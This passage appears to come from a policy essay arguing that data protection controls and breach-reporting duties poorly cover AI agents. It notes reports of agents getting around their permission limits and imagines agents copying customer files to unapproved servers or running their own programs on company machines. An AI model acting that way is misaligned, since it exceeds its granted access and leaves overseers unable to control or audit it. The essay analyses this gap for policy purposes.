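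The protection is incomplete because companies design these controls around data. A filter that removes diagnoses won't stop a command to switch off a server. A human reviewer trained to spot an unfair refusal may not understand what an agent's code does. Data minimisation can even hinder investigations, since finding out why an agent deviated from its task requires detailed records of what it read and did.

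The controls also assume that agents can't get around the limits on their permissions, but some reportedly have. The company using an agent usually can't fix this by itself, because the developer trains the model and knows most about how it behaves in tests. Yet data protection law places most duties on the company using the agent.

Regulators would also hear about only some of these incidents. A company in India, South Korea or Australia might have to report a data breach if an agent copied customer files to an unapproved server. But data protection law wouldn't require the company to tell anyone if the agent used its access to run its own programs on the company's computers and touched no personal data.
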